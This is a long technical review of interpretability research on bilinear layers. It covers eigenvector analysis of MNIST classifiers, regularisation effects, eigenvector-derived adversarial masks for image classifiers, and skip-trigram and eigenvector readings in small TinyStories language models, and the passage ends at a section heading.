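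Without biases, the layer's output can depend on s only through s², at least along p. Most digits have a negative s. Among those, s² is below about 930 for the target-like images, between 930 and 4,600 for the False images, and above 4,600 for the complement-like ones, so no single threshold separates the False images from both other groups. Brightening an image also only scales the output of a layer without biases, so the output's sign cannot depend on an absolute amount of ink.

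Pearce and colleagues found that biases mattered on this toy task. Without biases, the network learned to use what the paper calls quadratic invariances, squared quantities that vary so little across the training images that they can act as a constant. These did not generalise well. In the network trained with biases, the learned bias contributed negatively, as one would expect if the network outputs False unless an image matches the pattern strongly enough.

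Appending a constant 1 to the input makes the biases part of the matrix. The neuron above then has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, but the pixel entries of both eigenvectors are still multiples of p. The threshold therefore changes the spectrum slightly without adding a new pixel pattern.

### Three descriptions of the rule

Casper states the rule in terms of L1 distance, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn use a dot product, and Pearce and colleagues describe it as high cosine similarity to the target or its complement. The first two are nearly the same. If a target pixel t is 0 or 1, then |z − t| = t + z − 2tz for any grey value z between 0 and 1. Summed over the image, this gives

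L1 distance = (sum of the target's pixels) − 2s

so small and large distances correspond to high and low values of s. The match is exact for a black-and-white target and slightly off where the edge of the pen stroke is grey.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it is not a quadratic function of the image. For centred images, though, the condition that the cosine exceeds τ in size can be rewritten without the division:

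(p·y)² − τ²|p|²|y|² > 0

This is also quadratic, but the second term adds a small negative eigenvalue in every direction perpendicular to p. On a purely black-and-white image, each centred pixel is ½ or −½, so |y|² is always 784/4 = 196, and the second term is a constant that a bias can supply. MNIST images are close enough to black and white that a network could do well with either version.

Centring matters more for cosine similarity than for the other two descriptions. Without it, a black-and-white target and its complement are perpendicular instead of opposite, since no pixel is white in both. Images similar to one or the other then lie in two separate cones, which a single squared dot product can't represent.

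### Why the small eigenvalues fade

Pearce and colleagues do not attribute the disappearance of the two smaller eigenvectors to a particular regulariser, but weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, would have this effect. In their digit classifiers, weight decay shrank the tail of small eigenvalues and left the eigenvectors much the same.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a network that adds up the outputs of neurons computing (w·x)². Its matrix is the sum of the wwᵀ, so the sum of the squared weights equals the trace of that matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Weight decay therefore penalises the trace, as *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (2025) points out. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equivalence to attribute the low-rank structure of quadratic networks to this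 penalty.

For bilinear neurons with output weights fixed at 1 or −1, a similar argument covers both positive and negative eigenvalues. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces a matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ is 2Σ|λᵢ|. Penalising squared weights therefore penalises the absolute values of the eigenvalues, which sets small ones to zero instead of only shrinking them. Suppose fitting the data alone would give eigenvalues of 10, 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss is half the squared error in the matrix plus the sum of the |λᵢ|. The minimum is then at 9, 0 and 0. In real training, the output weights also change and the loss is different, but a pattern that helps with only a few training images is still the first to disappear.

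### How much the test proves

The experiment shows that a trained network's eigenvectors can be a picture of the rule it computes. A network could have reached similar accuracy with dozens of eigenvectors, none of which looked like the target. Reading the target directly from the weights is also an advantage over the earlier solution, which required a hint and some guesswork. But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn intervened on their network's neurons and measured how much of its behaviour their explanation covered, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two pictures.

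This was an easy test of reading unknown rules, because the answer had been public for more than a year and a single bilinear neuron can express the rule exactly. Enough examples of such a simple rule can also determine the matrix a network learns. *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets* (2020) proves that if a rule is a sum of r squared linear functions of n random inputs, any network of squared neurons that exactly fits enough examples, a number proportional to nr, must have the same matrix as the rule, however wide the network is. The theorem doesn't apply directly here, because Casper's labels give only the sign of the output and digits are not random inputs. But it suggests that recovering a one-square rule from tens of thousands of images shouldn't be very surprising. The puzzle was meant to stop researchers from choosing tasks that suit their methods,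 and reusing it with a bilinear network again matches the task to the method.

Other tests with known answers have the same bias. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* trained networks on the sum of two products that shared one input. In the bilinear network, individual neurons specialised in one product or the other, and pruning removed nearly all of the first product while keeping over 90% of the second. A ReLU network mixed the two. But the target was itself built from products, and the paper warns that the results may not carry over to unstructured perceptual tasks.

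Casper's second puzzle would have been a harder test. A small transformer received two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112 and had to output 0 or 1. The hidden labelling program added and subtracted points according to several conditions, such as whether x² is less than 200√y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) explained most of the network's behaviour with two filters joined by a logical AND, but could not recover the program. They argued that the network didn't contain the program, because it had mostly memorised its training examples and filled in the gaps. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk".

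A bilinear layer could represent even this rule exactly. If x and y are coded as one-hot vectors a and b, any table L of labels can be written as aᵀLb. The eigenvectors would break the table into patterns over x and patterns over y, but these patterns need not resemble the program's inequalities. An experiment with this rule would have tested whether the decomposition is still useful when a network fits the labels without learning the rule behind them.

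A different test would make a smaller change to the first puzzle by adding a third threshold on s, so that the labels alternate True, False, True, False. The rule would then be cubic in s, and one bilinear layer could no longer compute it from s alone. The network might still label many images correctly, and its top eigenvector might still look like a handwritten 1. Someone who didn't know the rule would then see a convincing picture of the target but misunderstand what the labels meant.

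## Overfitted pixels and adversarial masks

The digit classifiers whose eigenvectors look like pen strokes were all trained on noisy images. Classifiers trained on clean images are almost as accurate, but their top eigenvectors are speckled, with large weights on scattered pixels near the border, where MNIST images rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. They present it as a practical use of the method, since the problem is visible in the weights without running the network on any images.

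### What removes the edge pixels

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues used "latent noise", which adds normally distributed random numbers to the pixels and to the input of every later layer, with a standard deviation about a third of the input's. Latent noise removed the large border weights and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%, or 29 more correct images out of 10,000. Weight decay smoothed the fine speckle but lowered accuracy. A network trained with both methods was as accurate as one trained with neither, so two equally accurate networks can have weights that look very different.

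The longer paper suggests that the pixel noise accounted for most of the effect, because noise added only to the internal activations had no measurable effect. At five levels of pixel noise, from none to the strongest, test accuracy was 97.6%, 98.1%, 98.1%, 97.8% and 97.2%. Pearce and colleagues give the strongest noise a norm of 1 and the average digit a norm of about 0.3. These must be root-mean-square values per pixel, since the ordinary length of an MNIST digit is about 9. The strongest noise is therefore about three times as large as the digit, though a person can still recognize the digit. The eigenvectors look more like digits as the noise increases, but at the strongest level the network is less accurate than with no noise.

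Pearce and colleagues tried several other treatments, and none of them worked as well:

- Shifting the training images by up to 7 pixels turned the overfitted pixels into smooth patches. It also split some features into several eigenvectors that detect the same pattern in different places.
- Rotating the images by up to 40 degrees made the features broader but left patches near the edges.
- Blurring smoothed the features a little and blurred the overfitted edge pixels along with them.
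- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't help even at rates above one half.
- Perlin noise, which varies smoothly across the image, did worst of all the kinds of noise and left the overfitting in place.
- Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, gave lower accuracy and less readable eigenvectors than normal noise.

Accuracy would not have revealed the overfitting at the edges. Moderate rotation without noise gave 98.0% and noise without rotation gave 98.1%, but only the noise removed the edge patches. Test images, like training images, rarely have ink at the border, so the weights there have little effect on test accuracy.

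### Why the edge weights survive

A pixel affects the network only through its own column of the embedding matrix E, and the gradient for that column is proportional to the pixel's brightness. If a pixel is black in every training image, the column's gradient is always zero and the column keeps its random starting values, apart from any weight decay. If the pixel is lit in only a few images, those images alone determine how the column changes. AdamW, the optimiser used for these models, probably amplifies their effect, because it divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. After a long run of zeros, a single image in which the pixel is lit can move the weight a long way.

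Border weights can therefore be leftovers from the random start or fits to a few odd images, and only the fits are overfitting in the strict sense. Comparing several training runs would help separate the two, because leftovers should differ from run to run, while fits to the same odd images should partly agree.

At the longer paper's default settings, weight decay is too slow to clear leftover initial weights. The learning rate starts at 0.001, the decay coefficient is 1.0, and a batch holds 2,048 images, so one pass through the 60,000 training images takes about 30 steps. With the learning rate falling gradually to zero, a weight that never receives a gradient keeps about three quarters of its starting value after 20 passes and about a quarter after 100. The workshop models used batches of 100, so they took about twenty times as many steps per pass, with half the decay coefficient. This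 may be why weight decay visibly cleaned up their eigenvectors but had little effect on those in the longer paper.

Noise acts on these weights directly. Let M = EᵀQE be a digit's interaction matrix in pixel coordinates, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image z. The variance of the digit's score is then

4σ²|Mz|² + 2σ⁴ Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M. Random variation in the scores raises the average loss, so training has a reason to reduce both terms. The entry of Mz for an edge pixel p is the sum of Mₚⱼzⱼ over all pixels j. It can be large even when p itself is black, because it depends on the weights that connect p to the pixels of the stroke. On clean images those weights do nothing, but with noise they cost something on every image.

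This also suggests why the other treatments fail. Shifted, rotated and blurred digits are still smooth shapes, and Perlin noise is smooth, so neighbouring pixels still vary together. These treatments therefore barely test sharp contrasts between adjacent edge pixels, whereas independent noise varies all of them. This explanation is incomplete, because salt-and-pepper noise also treats pixels independently and did worse than normal noise.

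### Two regularisers, two kinds of spectrum

Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves about how noise affects the spectrum. In the main text of the longer paper, they say that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum and cite an appendix. In that appendix, they find that input noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and that weight decay reduces it.

The appendix measures this number with (L1/L2)², where L1 is the sum of the absolute values in a list and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. For k equal nonzero values and any number of zeros, the result is exactly k. For unequal values, it falls between 1 and the number of nonzero entries. One eigenvalue of 10 alone gives 1, and adding a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1 raises the result to 20²/101, or about 4. If those hundred eigenvalues were 1 instead, the result would be about 60, even though the largest would still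 be ten times the size of any other. The measure depends only on the eigenvalues' relative magnitudes, since multiplying them all by a nonzero constant doesn't change the result.

Pearce and colleagues applied the same measure to the pixel values of the top five eigenvectors, to estimate how many pixels each one uses. Noise made the eigenvectors sparser, while weight decay had little effect on them. The contradiction may come from a labelling slip. The appendix has heat maps for eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and the caption swaps the two, so anyone who trusts it will mistake the drop in the number of pixels for a drop in rank. The appendix's text agrees with the titles on the heat maps, which makes it more credible than the caption. According to the text, noise gives more eigenvectors, each using fewer pixels.

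The variance formula supports the same conclusion. Both of its terms grow with the squares of the eigenvalues, since |Mz|² is the sum of λᵢ²(vᵢ·z)². Ten eigenvalues of 0.1 have the same total as one eigenvalue of 1, but their squares sum to 0.1 instead of 1. A penalty on squares therefore favours spreading a score over many eigenvectors.

Weight decay does the opposite. In the simpler case described earlier, with output weights fixed at 1 or −1, it removes small eigenvalues but penalizes one eigenvalue of 8 as much as eight eigenvalues of 1. In the digit classifier, training also adjusts the output weights, and weight decay pushes more strongly toward few components.

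Take a neuron with weight vectors w and v, and let p be its column in the classification head, which holds its weight for each of the ten digits. Multiplying w by 2 and dividing v or p by 2 changes nothing in the output, which depends on the lengths of the vectors only through the product s = |p||w||v|. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared lengths. Since the arithmetic mean of three non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean,

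|p|² + |w|² + |v|² ≥ 3(|p|²|w|²|v|²)^(1/3) = 3s^(2/3)

with equality when the three lengths are equal. A neuron of size s thus costs at least 3s^(2/3). One neuron of size 8 costs 12, two of size 4 cost about 15, and eight of size 1 cost 24. When a single strong component can do the work of several weak ones, it is cheaper.

The bound is written in terms of neurons, each of which can supply one positive and one negative eigenvalue to each digit's matrix. For a single digit, the absolute values of that pair add up to |w||v| times the neuron's output weight. The penalty therefore favours few neurons more directly than it favours few eigenvalues. It also applies to all ten digits at once, because they share the same neurons. The lowest possible penalty for a whole layer depends on how small the weights can be when one set of neurons serves every digit, which can't be determined from any single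 digit's spectrum. This minimum is a joint property of the tensor, although the inequality itself involves only three lengths.

AdamW only approximates this penalty. If α/2 times the sum of squared weights is added to the loss, plain gradient descent stops changing the weights when each weight θ satisfies g = −αθ, where g is the gradient of the original loss. AdamW divides g by r, a running measure of gradient size, but doesn't divide the decay term, so the balance is closer to g = −αrθ. In effect, each weight has its own penalty strength, which is larger where gradients have been larger. So the three lengths need not end up equal, and the 2/3 power indicates a tendency rather than the exact trained spectrum. Decay also applies to the embedding matrix, but all the neurons share that matrix, so its penalty can't be assigned to individual neurons.

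### A gate that roughly keeps the eigenvectors

The spectra above belong to layers with no gate, which are slightly less accurate than gated ones on some tasks. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* proposes a gate mild enough to keep readable eigenvectors while improving performance. The layer computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), and with the settings used in the experiments,

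σ(t) = (t − 0.01 sgn(t)) / (1 + 0.5|t|)

where sgn(t) is the sign of t. For small inputs, the gate is nearly t itself, apart from a small jump at zero, and the layer is nearly bilinear. At t = 1 the gate is 0.66, at t = 10 it is about 1.67, and it never goes beyond 2 in size. This stops the output from growing with the square of the input.

One can get eigenvectors from such a layer by ignoring the gate and decomposing the matrix that W, V and the output weights would give in a bilinear layer. The paper shows that these eigenvectors are similar to bilinear ones, as described earlier, and that the first few eigenvalues for the digits 5 to 9 are much larger than the rest. The decomposition is no longer exact, so it would be more useful to measure how accurately the top eigenvectors reproduce the gated layer's scores, but the paper doesn't test this.

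The paper also lacks a control. One can ignore the gate in a ReLU or SwiGLU layer just as easily. Both kinds of network were trained for the paper's accuracy comparison, but it doesn't report their eigenvectors, which may also look like digits. All the networks in the eigenvector comparison were trained with input noise of standard deviation 1, the level at which Pearce and colleagues found the most digit-like patterns, so the noise may explain much of the resemblance to digits.

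The image accuracies are averages over five runs of separate two-layer networks. On MNIST, accuracy was nearly the same with the new gate (97.85%) as without a gate (97.80%). The gate helped more on Fashion-MNIST, raising accuracy from 84.61% to 86.16%, though a GLU with the smooth GELU gate reached 86.81%. In four-layer transformers trained on the children's stories, the final loss was 1.902 with the new gate and 1.907 for the bilinear model. The gate therefore recovers some of the lost performance, and its eigenvectors resemble those of a bilinear layer. It is still unknown whether the new gate preserves those eigenvectors better than an ordinary gate would.

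### Turning an eigenvector into an attack

If an eigenvector describes what the network responds to, we should be able to use it to fool the network. Pearce and colleagues built adversarial masks, fixed patterns added to any image to make the network misread it as a chosen digit. They computed the masks from the weights, without any training or runs of the network.

Using the top eigenvector for 3 as a mask would raise the scores of other digits as well as 3. The spectral theorem guarantees that eigenvectors of the same matrix are perpendicular, but not eigenvectors of different matrices. Digits share strokes, so a pattern that matches a 3 will usually match part of an 8.

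The pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse for matrices that aren't square, corrects for this overlap. If the rows of a matrix V are ten eigenvectors, and none is a linear combination of the others, the pseudoinverse is V⁺ = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹, and its ten columns are the masks. Mask mᵢ is the shortest vector that satisfies vᵢ·mᵢ = 1 and vⱼ·mᵢ = 0 for the other nine eigenvectors.

With just two patterns a and b of length one and overlap r = a·b, the mask for a is

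m = (a − rb)/(1 − r²)

The mask m satisfies a·m = 1 and b·m = 0. The formula removes the part of a that it shares with b and scales up the rest. If r = 0.6, the mask has length 1.25, and if r = 0.9, it has length 2.3, so more similar patterns need stronger masks. The mask for the 3 doesn't look like a 3 because much of what makes the eigenvector recognisable is shared with other digits, and the pseudoinverse subtracts it.

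Pearce and colleagues describe the set as the top ten positive eigenvectors but don't specify which digits they come from. If all ten came from one digit's matrix and the calculation used the embedding's coordinates, the eigenvectors would already be perpendicular and the pseudoinverse would return them unchanged. The set must therefore include several digits, or the calculation must use the pixel versions of the eigenvectors, which need not be perpendicular. In the first case, the method goes a little beyond single-matrix algebra because it combines separate eigendecompositions. Either way, it only inverts a ten-by-ten matrix of overlaps and does not require the third-order tensor.

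The mask's effect on its own eigenvector is easy to calculate. Adding ε times the mask to an image z changes v·z to v·z + ε, so the eigenvector activation changes by

λ(2ε(v·z) + ε²)

For a positive λ and a positive ε, this is an increase only if v·z is greater than −ε/2. If an image matches the negative part of the eigenvector, adding the mask at first lowers the activation, and the same mask with its sign reversed would work better. The mask leaves the activations of the other nine eigenvectors in the set unchanged, but it can change those of all the rest, including the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, which are the largest in magnitude in several of the published spectra. The algebra guarantees the effect on the chosen eigenvector, but an experiment is needed to show whether the network then classifies the image as a 3.

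Pearce and colleagues ran that experiment on a classifier trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15. They averaged the results over masks from the top three eigenvectors for the chosen digit and compared them with results from masks whose pixels had been randomly shuffled. The real masks lowered accuracy significantly more than the shuffled ones and made the classifier misread more images as the chosen digit.

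This is better evidence than a picture because it shows that changing the input along a direction derived from an eigenvector changes the decision as predicted. But the baseline is fairly weak. A shuffled mask has the same overall strength but looks much like independent pixel noise, which the network was trained to tolerate. A mask made by subtracting an average 8 from an average 3 would be a harder comparison, because it would also have smooth, digit-related structure but require no access to the weights.

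A more direct way to design a mask uses D, the matrix for the chosen digit minus the matrix for the true one, in pixel coordinates. Adding a mask m to an image z changes the difference between the two scores by 2mᵀDz + mᵀDm. For a small mask of fixed length, the first term dominates and the best direction is Dz, which depends on the image. The second term is the same for every image, and the top eigenvector of D maximises it. Comparing the pseudoinverse masks with these would show how close they come to the strongest possible attack, and would again require only one symmetric matrix.

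### A mask made only of edge pixels

For the second attack, Pearce and colleagues returned to a classifier trained without regularisation and kept only the part of the mask on the outer edge, where pixels are active in fewer than 1% of images. This mask also lowered accuracy and steered the network towards the chosen digit more than its random counterpart, without altering the digit's strokes. Finding the rarely active pixels requires some statistics from the dataset, so this mask doesn't come from the weights alone.

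The result confirms that the border weights matter. They contribute almost nothing on ordinary images because the border has no ink for them to multiply. Adding ink there changes v·z by the overlap between the mask and the border weights, which changes the score.

Pearce and colleagues connect their masks to a 2019 argument by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who traced adversarial examples to features of the data that help prediction but are easy to disturb. This fits the edge mask less well, since pixels that are nearly always black can't help much with prediction. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (Tanay, Andrews and Griffin, 2018) is a closer match. It shows on MNIST that a network can easily be made more vulnerable, and finds that fully connected layers are vulnerable when they respond strongly to directions in which the data hardly vary. Border pixels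 are the clearest example, and independent noise makes them vary during training. A network trained with noise should therefore resist the edge mask, but Pearce and colleagues report that attack only for the unregularised classifier.

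## Word predictions in a one-layer story model

Pearce and colleagues also tried the method on language in their workshop paper, and called the results preliminary. They couldn't display a language model's eigenvectors as pictures, as researchers can with an image classifier's, or test them by adding ink to an image. They had to describe each eigenvector by the passages that activate it, which leaves more to judgement.

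The model is a single-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It has 22 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 lower-case tokens, the words and word fragments that it reads and predicts. Eight attention heads first bring in information from earlier in the text. A bilinear layer with 3,072 neurons then takes a vector of 1,024 numbers as input. The model writes recognisable stories, but they don't always make sense. In one, a girl called Lily sees a big red ball in the sky and gets it from a store.

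Pearce and colleagues left out biases and normalisation, which usually rescales each vector before a layer. Dropping normalisation had no effect on the validation loss, and it keeps the scores an exact sum of contributions from single tokens and pairs. With rescaling, the scores would not separate this way, because they would be divided by a length that depends on all the tokens together.

### How a token enters the quadratic form

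The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Suppose the current token is B and the candidate is C. Let e be B's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input. Each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. If a head gives weight α to an earlier token A with embedding a, it contributes αHa, where H is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. Let m be the sum of everything the heads bring in. The bilinear layer receives x = e + m, and the score for C is

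u·x + xᵀQx

Here u is C's row in the unembedding, the model's final matrix, and Q is the interaction matrix for u. The term u·x is there because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. The digit classifiers had no such bypass, so their eigenvectors accounted for the whole score. Here they account only for the second term, which expands to

xᵀQx = eᵀQe + 2eᵀQm + mᵀQm

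The first part depends only on the current token, so it adds to the model's bigrams, its predictions of the next token from the current one alone. The second part pairs the current token with each token that the attention heads bring in. It scores patterns of the form "A … B C", which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls skip-trigrams. The third part pairs the tokens that the heads bring in with each other.

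Sharkey had already derived this expansion in tensor notation, with four terms instead of three. There are four because a token's embedding can reach each of the two projections, W and V, either directly or through attention. Symmetrising Q merges the two mixed cases. Computing the terms doesn't require the tensor. If f(x) = xᵀQx, then 2eᵀQm = f(e + m) − f(e) − f(m), so three runs of the layer give all three terms.

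Elhage and colleagues had read similar tables from their attention-only transformers. In those models, B affects only how much attention A receives, and A then affects C through the head's matrix. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The bilinear layer's contribution, 2αeᵀQHa, depends on all three tokens jointly, so it can in principle correct this mistake.

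A table for one head only partly explains a prediction because it omits α, which depends on the whole text. A large entry for A and B has no effect if the head doesn't attend to A whenever B is the current token. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* gives a more general reason for caution by proving that, in networks that process nested brackets, one layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network as a whole still works.

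### What the matrix entries contain

The simplest table lists the tokens associated with "girl", weighting each by the sum of the direct path u·e and the bilinear term eᵀQe. The ten highest-weighted preceding tokens are "little", "the", "young", "small", "poor", "good", "birthday", "another", "first" and "kind". The ten highest-weighted following tokens are "named", "who", "nodded", "called", "hugged", "touched", "names", "cried", "s" and "name". Most of these are expected in a children's story. "Names" and "name" are odder, and may appear because the model represents them much like "named". The table leaves out any contribution from "girl" attending to itself.

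Because the table adds the two paths together, it doesn't show what the bilinear layer contributes. Pearce and colleagues separated the paths in another model, which was half as wide and had no regularisation. On the direct path, the largest weights are for "each other" (2.41) and "exper-ience" (2.16). In the bilinear layer, the largest are for "capt-ured" (1.14) and "capt-ained" (1.08), followed by several endings for "st", including those that form "stalk", "stale" and the non-words "stident" and "stield". The layer also extends "pre" partway towards "precise" and "prepare".

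Pearce and colleagues conclude that the bilinear layer concentrates on fragments whose ending depends on context. This reasonably describes which fragments have large entries. But eᵀQe is the same in every context, so these entries can't explain how context determines whether the model predicts "stalk" or "stale". That has to come from terms involving m, which the table leaves out. They also noticed strange pairs with high weights, which they thought might come from noise or the limited rank of the matrices, and left the question for later.

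The three-token patterns for quotation marks are much clearer. With C fixed as the quotation mark, each head has one weight for every pair of A and B, about 17 million in all. In head 0.2, 99 of the 100 largest weights pair a verb of speech with a comma or colon. "Saying" with a comma comes first at 3.79, and "told" with a comma is twentieth at 3.02. Quotation marks in these stories only open or close speech, so this head helps predict the ones that open it.

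Several other heads help to close the quotation, above all head 0.5. Its largest weights pair an earlier quotation mark with a comma (18.67) and an exclamation mark (15.27). It also pairs the earlier mark with "say" (8.12) and "exclaimed" (6.71), so it makes new speech more likely once someone has spoken.

Chance could hardly produce 99 such pairs among 17 million possibilities, but the pairs are not independent findings. Each weight is a product of embeddings with a fixed matrix, so if "shout" and "yell" have similar embeddings, their weights with a comma will be similar too. The list is better evidence for one rule that covers many verbs than for a separate rule for each pair.

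None of these readings used an eigenvector. With the next token fixed, a head's table comes from the single matrix QH. Listing what follows "girl" involves all 4,096 possible next tokens, but running the layer once on the embedding of "girl" gives all the bilinear terms. Neither calculation requires building a head's full three-token table, which would have about 69 billion entries.

### Eigenvectors for "swim"

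Large entries show which tokens interact, but they don't summarise what the layer does for a given prediction. To get a summary, Pearce and colleagues took the eigenvectors of the interaction matrix for "swim" and looked at the passages that activated each one most. An eigenvector's activation depends on v·x. Once the attention weights are known, v·x is a sum with one term per token, so they could colour each token by its contribution.

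The squaring also explains why these passages tend to combine an immediate context with a broader one. Since x = e + m,

λ(v·x)² = λ(v·e)² + 2λ(v·e)(v·m) + λ(v·m)²

If the current token contributes 1 to v·x and the earlier text contributes 2, the activation is 9λ. Separately they would give λ and 4λ. The remaining 4λ comes from the product of the two contributions, which raises the activation when a suitable current token appears in a suitable story, somewhat like a logical AND.

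The first attempt used the plain output direction for "swim", and some of the eigenvectors were about grammar. The second positive one responded to "love to", which almost any verb can follow, and the second negative one responded to an unfinished "let's", where no verb fits. The eigenvectors also reflected the meaning of "swim". According to Pearce and colleagues' web summary, the first feature for the word responded to the sea and the second was mostly grammatical.

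To remove the grammar, they subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs ("run", "climb", "eat", "see", "smell", "walk", "fly", "sit" and "sleep") from the direction for "swim". The interaction matrix is linear in the output direction u, so this subtracts the average of the nine verbs' matrices from the matrix for "swim". If each verb's matrix is a shared part G plus a part of its own, G cancels exactly, but the nine verbs' own parts remain at one ninth of their strength with the sign reversed. An eigenvector of the difference might therefore respond to birds because they make "fly" more likely, and have nothing to do with swimming.

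Explaining why a model prefers one word to another requires neither tensors nor a bilinear layer. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found the same problem in ordinary language models. GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and standard methods attribute this mostly to "from", which only explains the "-ing". Asking why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" points to "dog", and comparing "barking" with "walking" points to "stop". In tests on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, these contrastive explanations matched the words that enforce a grammatical rule better than standard explanations did. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) likewise divides the difference between two tokens' scores among the input words.

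Subtracting nine verbs in the same form as "swim" removes much of the grammar they share with it. Subtracting "swimming" instead would probably remove much of the part related to water and leave the grammar.

After the subtraction, most of the eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues examined seemed to have a single theme. The fourth positive eigenvector responds to stories about aquatic animals, and the second negative one responds to water that nobody swims in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The layer apparently uses this distinction to lower the score for "swim" where a simple association between water and swimming would raise it.

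The top positive eigenvector responds both to "love to", where "swim" would be a verb, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" would begin "swimsuit". So the subtraction didn't remove "love to" completely, perhaps because characters in these stories love to swim more often than they love to sit. Both responses depend on a pool or other water nearby, so they probably push v·x in the same direction, since otherwise the water's contribution would cancel one of them. If so, this eigenvector differs from the digit eigenvector that had one slant in its positive part and another in its negative part.

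The strongest negative eigenvector is the most surprising, because it lowers the score for "swim" when the story already contains words related to swimming. Pearce and colleagues report the same pattern for other output tokens and similar results for the quotation mark. They suggest that the bilinear layer cancels simpler predictions that the direct path and the attention heads have already made.

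Earlier work makes this plausible. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models copy, meaning they raise the score of a token they attend to. By their eigenvalue measure, 10 of 12 heads copied to a significant degree. If the story model's heads copy too, one mention of "swim" would raise its score at many later points, including places where no verb fits. A negative eigenvector could correct this, and would do so more strongly in stronger contexts, because doubling m doubles the heads' boost u·m but quadruples the penalty from (v·m)².

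Nobody has tested this explanation on the story model. A simple test would be to cancel the eigenvector's negative contribution to the score for "swim" and see whether the model then predicts "swim" too often in stories about swimming. Pearce and colleagues did not remove any of these eigenvectors or measure how much of the score the top few account for. They describe only a handful of the matrix's 1,024 eigenvectors, and only for very few output tokens.

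The labels also rest on judging top activations by eye, which can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron whose top-activating sentences had a clear theme within each dataset, but the theme changed between datasets. TinyStories is a single, very narrow dataset, so an eigenvector that seems to be about aquatic animals might look quite different on other text. This matters more for claims about what the weights mean in general than for explaining the model on children's stories.

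A coherent theme may appear even without training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features, on both trained and randomly initialised transformers. In many settings, an automatic explanation method gave similar scores to the features from both kinds of transformer. Eigenvectors are not autoencoder features, and here people judged them, but a similar control would be easy to run. Readers could label a mix of top passages for the eigenvectors and for random directions in the same 1,024-dimensional space, without knowing which were which.

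The water themes would probably survive such a test, since there is no reason to expect a random direction to favour ponds and fish when the output is "swim". Finer distinctions, such as the one between swimming and bathing, are less certain to survive. In their longer paper, Pearce and colleagues used a six-layer story model and did not return to "swim".

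## Features of small language models: a negation circuit and low-rank approximations

In a one-layer model, the bilinear layer's output goes straight to the unembedding, so any word in the vocabulary supplies an output direction u. In a deeper model, later layers process that output first, so a word's direction captures only part of an earlier layer's contribution. Pearce and colleagues therefore took their output directions for deeper models from sparse autoencoders. They used these directions to find a negation circuit in a six-layer story model and to survey how well a few eigenvectors approximate the features of three models.

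### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a vector of activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, with an encoder direction e and a decoder direction f. For an activation vector y, the encoder computes e·y for every feature, keeps the largest results as the features' activations z, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the directions f, each multiplied by its z. Training adjusts both sets of directions to bring this sum as close as possible to y.

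The dictionary can hold more features than y has dimensions because only a few are active at once. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* contrasts this with a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps only a few directions in total and so misses much of the structure in activations that spread over all dimensions. But an SAE can only represent a concept as a straight direction, so its features reflect that restriction as well as the model.

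The story model passes vectors of 512 numbers from layer to layer. Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the vectors that enter a bilinear layer and on those that leave it. Each SAE has 2,048 features and keeps the 30 largest values at each token, so the average feature is active on about 1.5% of tokens. A person labels a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and the words whose scores it raises.

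### The layer in feature coordinates

Take an output feature a, use its encoder direction as u, and call the resulting interaction matrix Qₐ. These SAEs have no encoder bias, so the feature's value before the selection of the top 30 is exactly xᵀQₐx. If the input x is itself a sum of input features, x = Σ z_b f_b, then

xᵀQₐx = Σ_b Σ_c z_b z_c (f_bᵀQₐf_c)

The interaction between input features b and c, f_bᵀQₐf_c, measures how much their joint presence adds to output feature a. It is a self-interaction when b and c are the same feature and otherwise a cross-interaction, which appears twice in the sum.

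The table for one output feature is FQₐFᵀ, where the rows of F are the input features' decoder directions, so computing it takes only matrix multiplication. Computing this table for every output feature gives the whole bilinear tensor in feature coordinates, which in the story model would have 2,048³ entries, about 8.6 billion.

The new coordinates are useful because they are sparse. When 30 input features are active at a given token, only 30 self-interactions and 435 pairs, out of about 2.1 million terms in the table, can contribute. A person can rank those few hundred terms and read the labels of the largest.

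The formula is exact for the SAE's reconstruction x̂, which differs from x by an error r = x − x̂. The true output also contains 2x̂ᵀQₐr + rᵀQₐr, which the table omits. This error doesn't affect the eigenvectors of Qₐ because they depend only on the layer's weights and u. Input features are then used only to label the eigenvectors.

### The negation circuit

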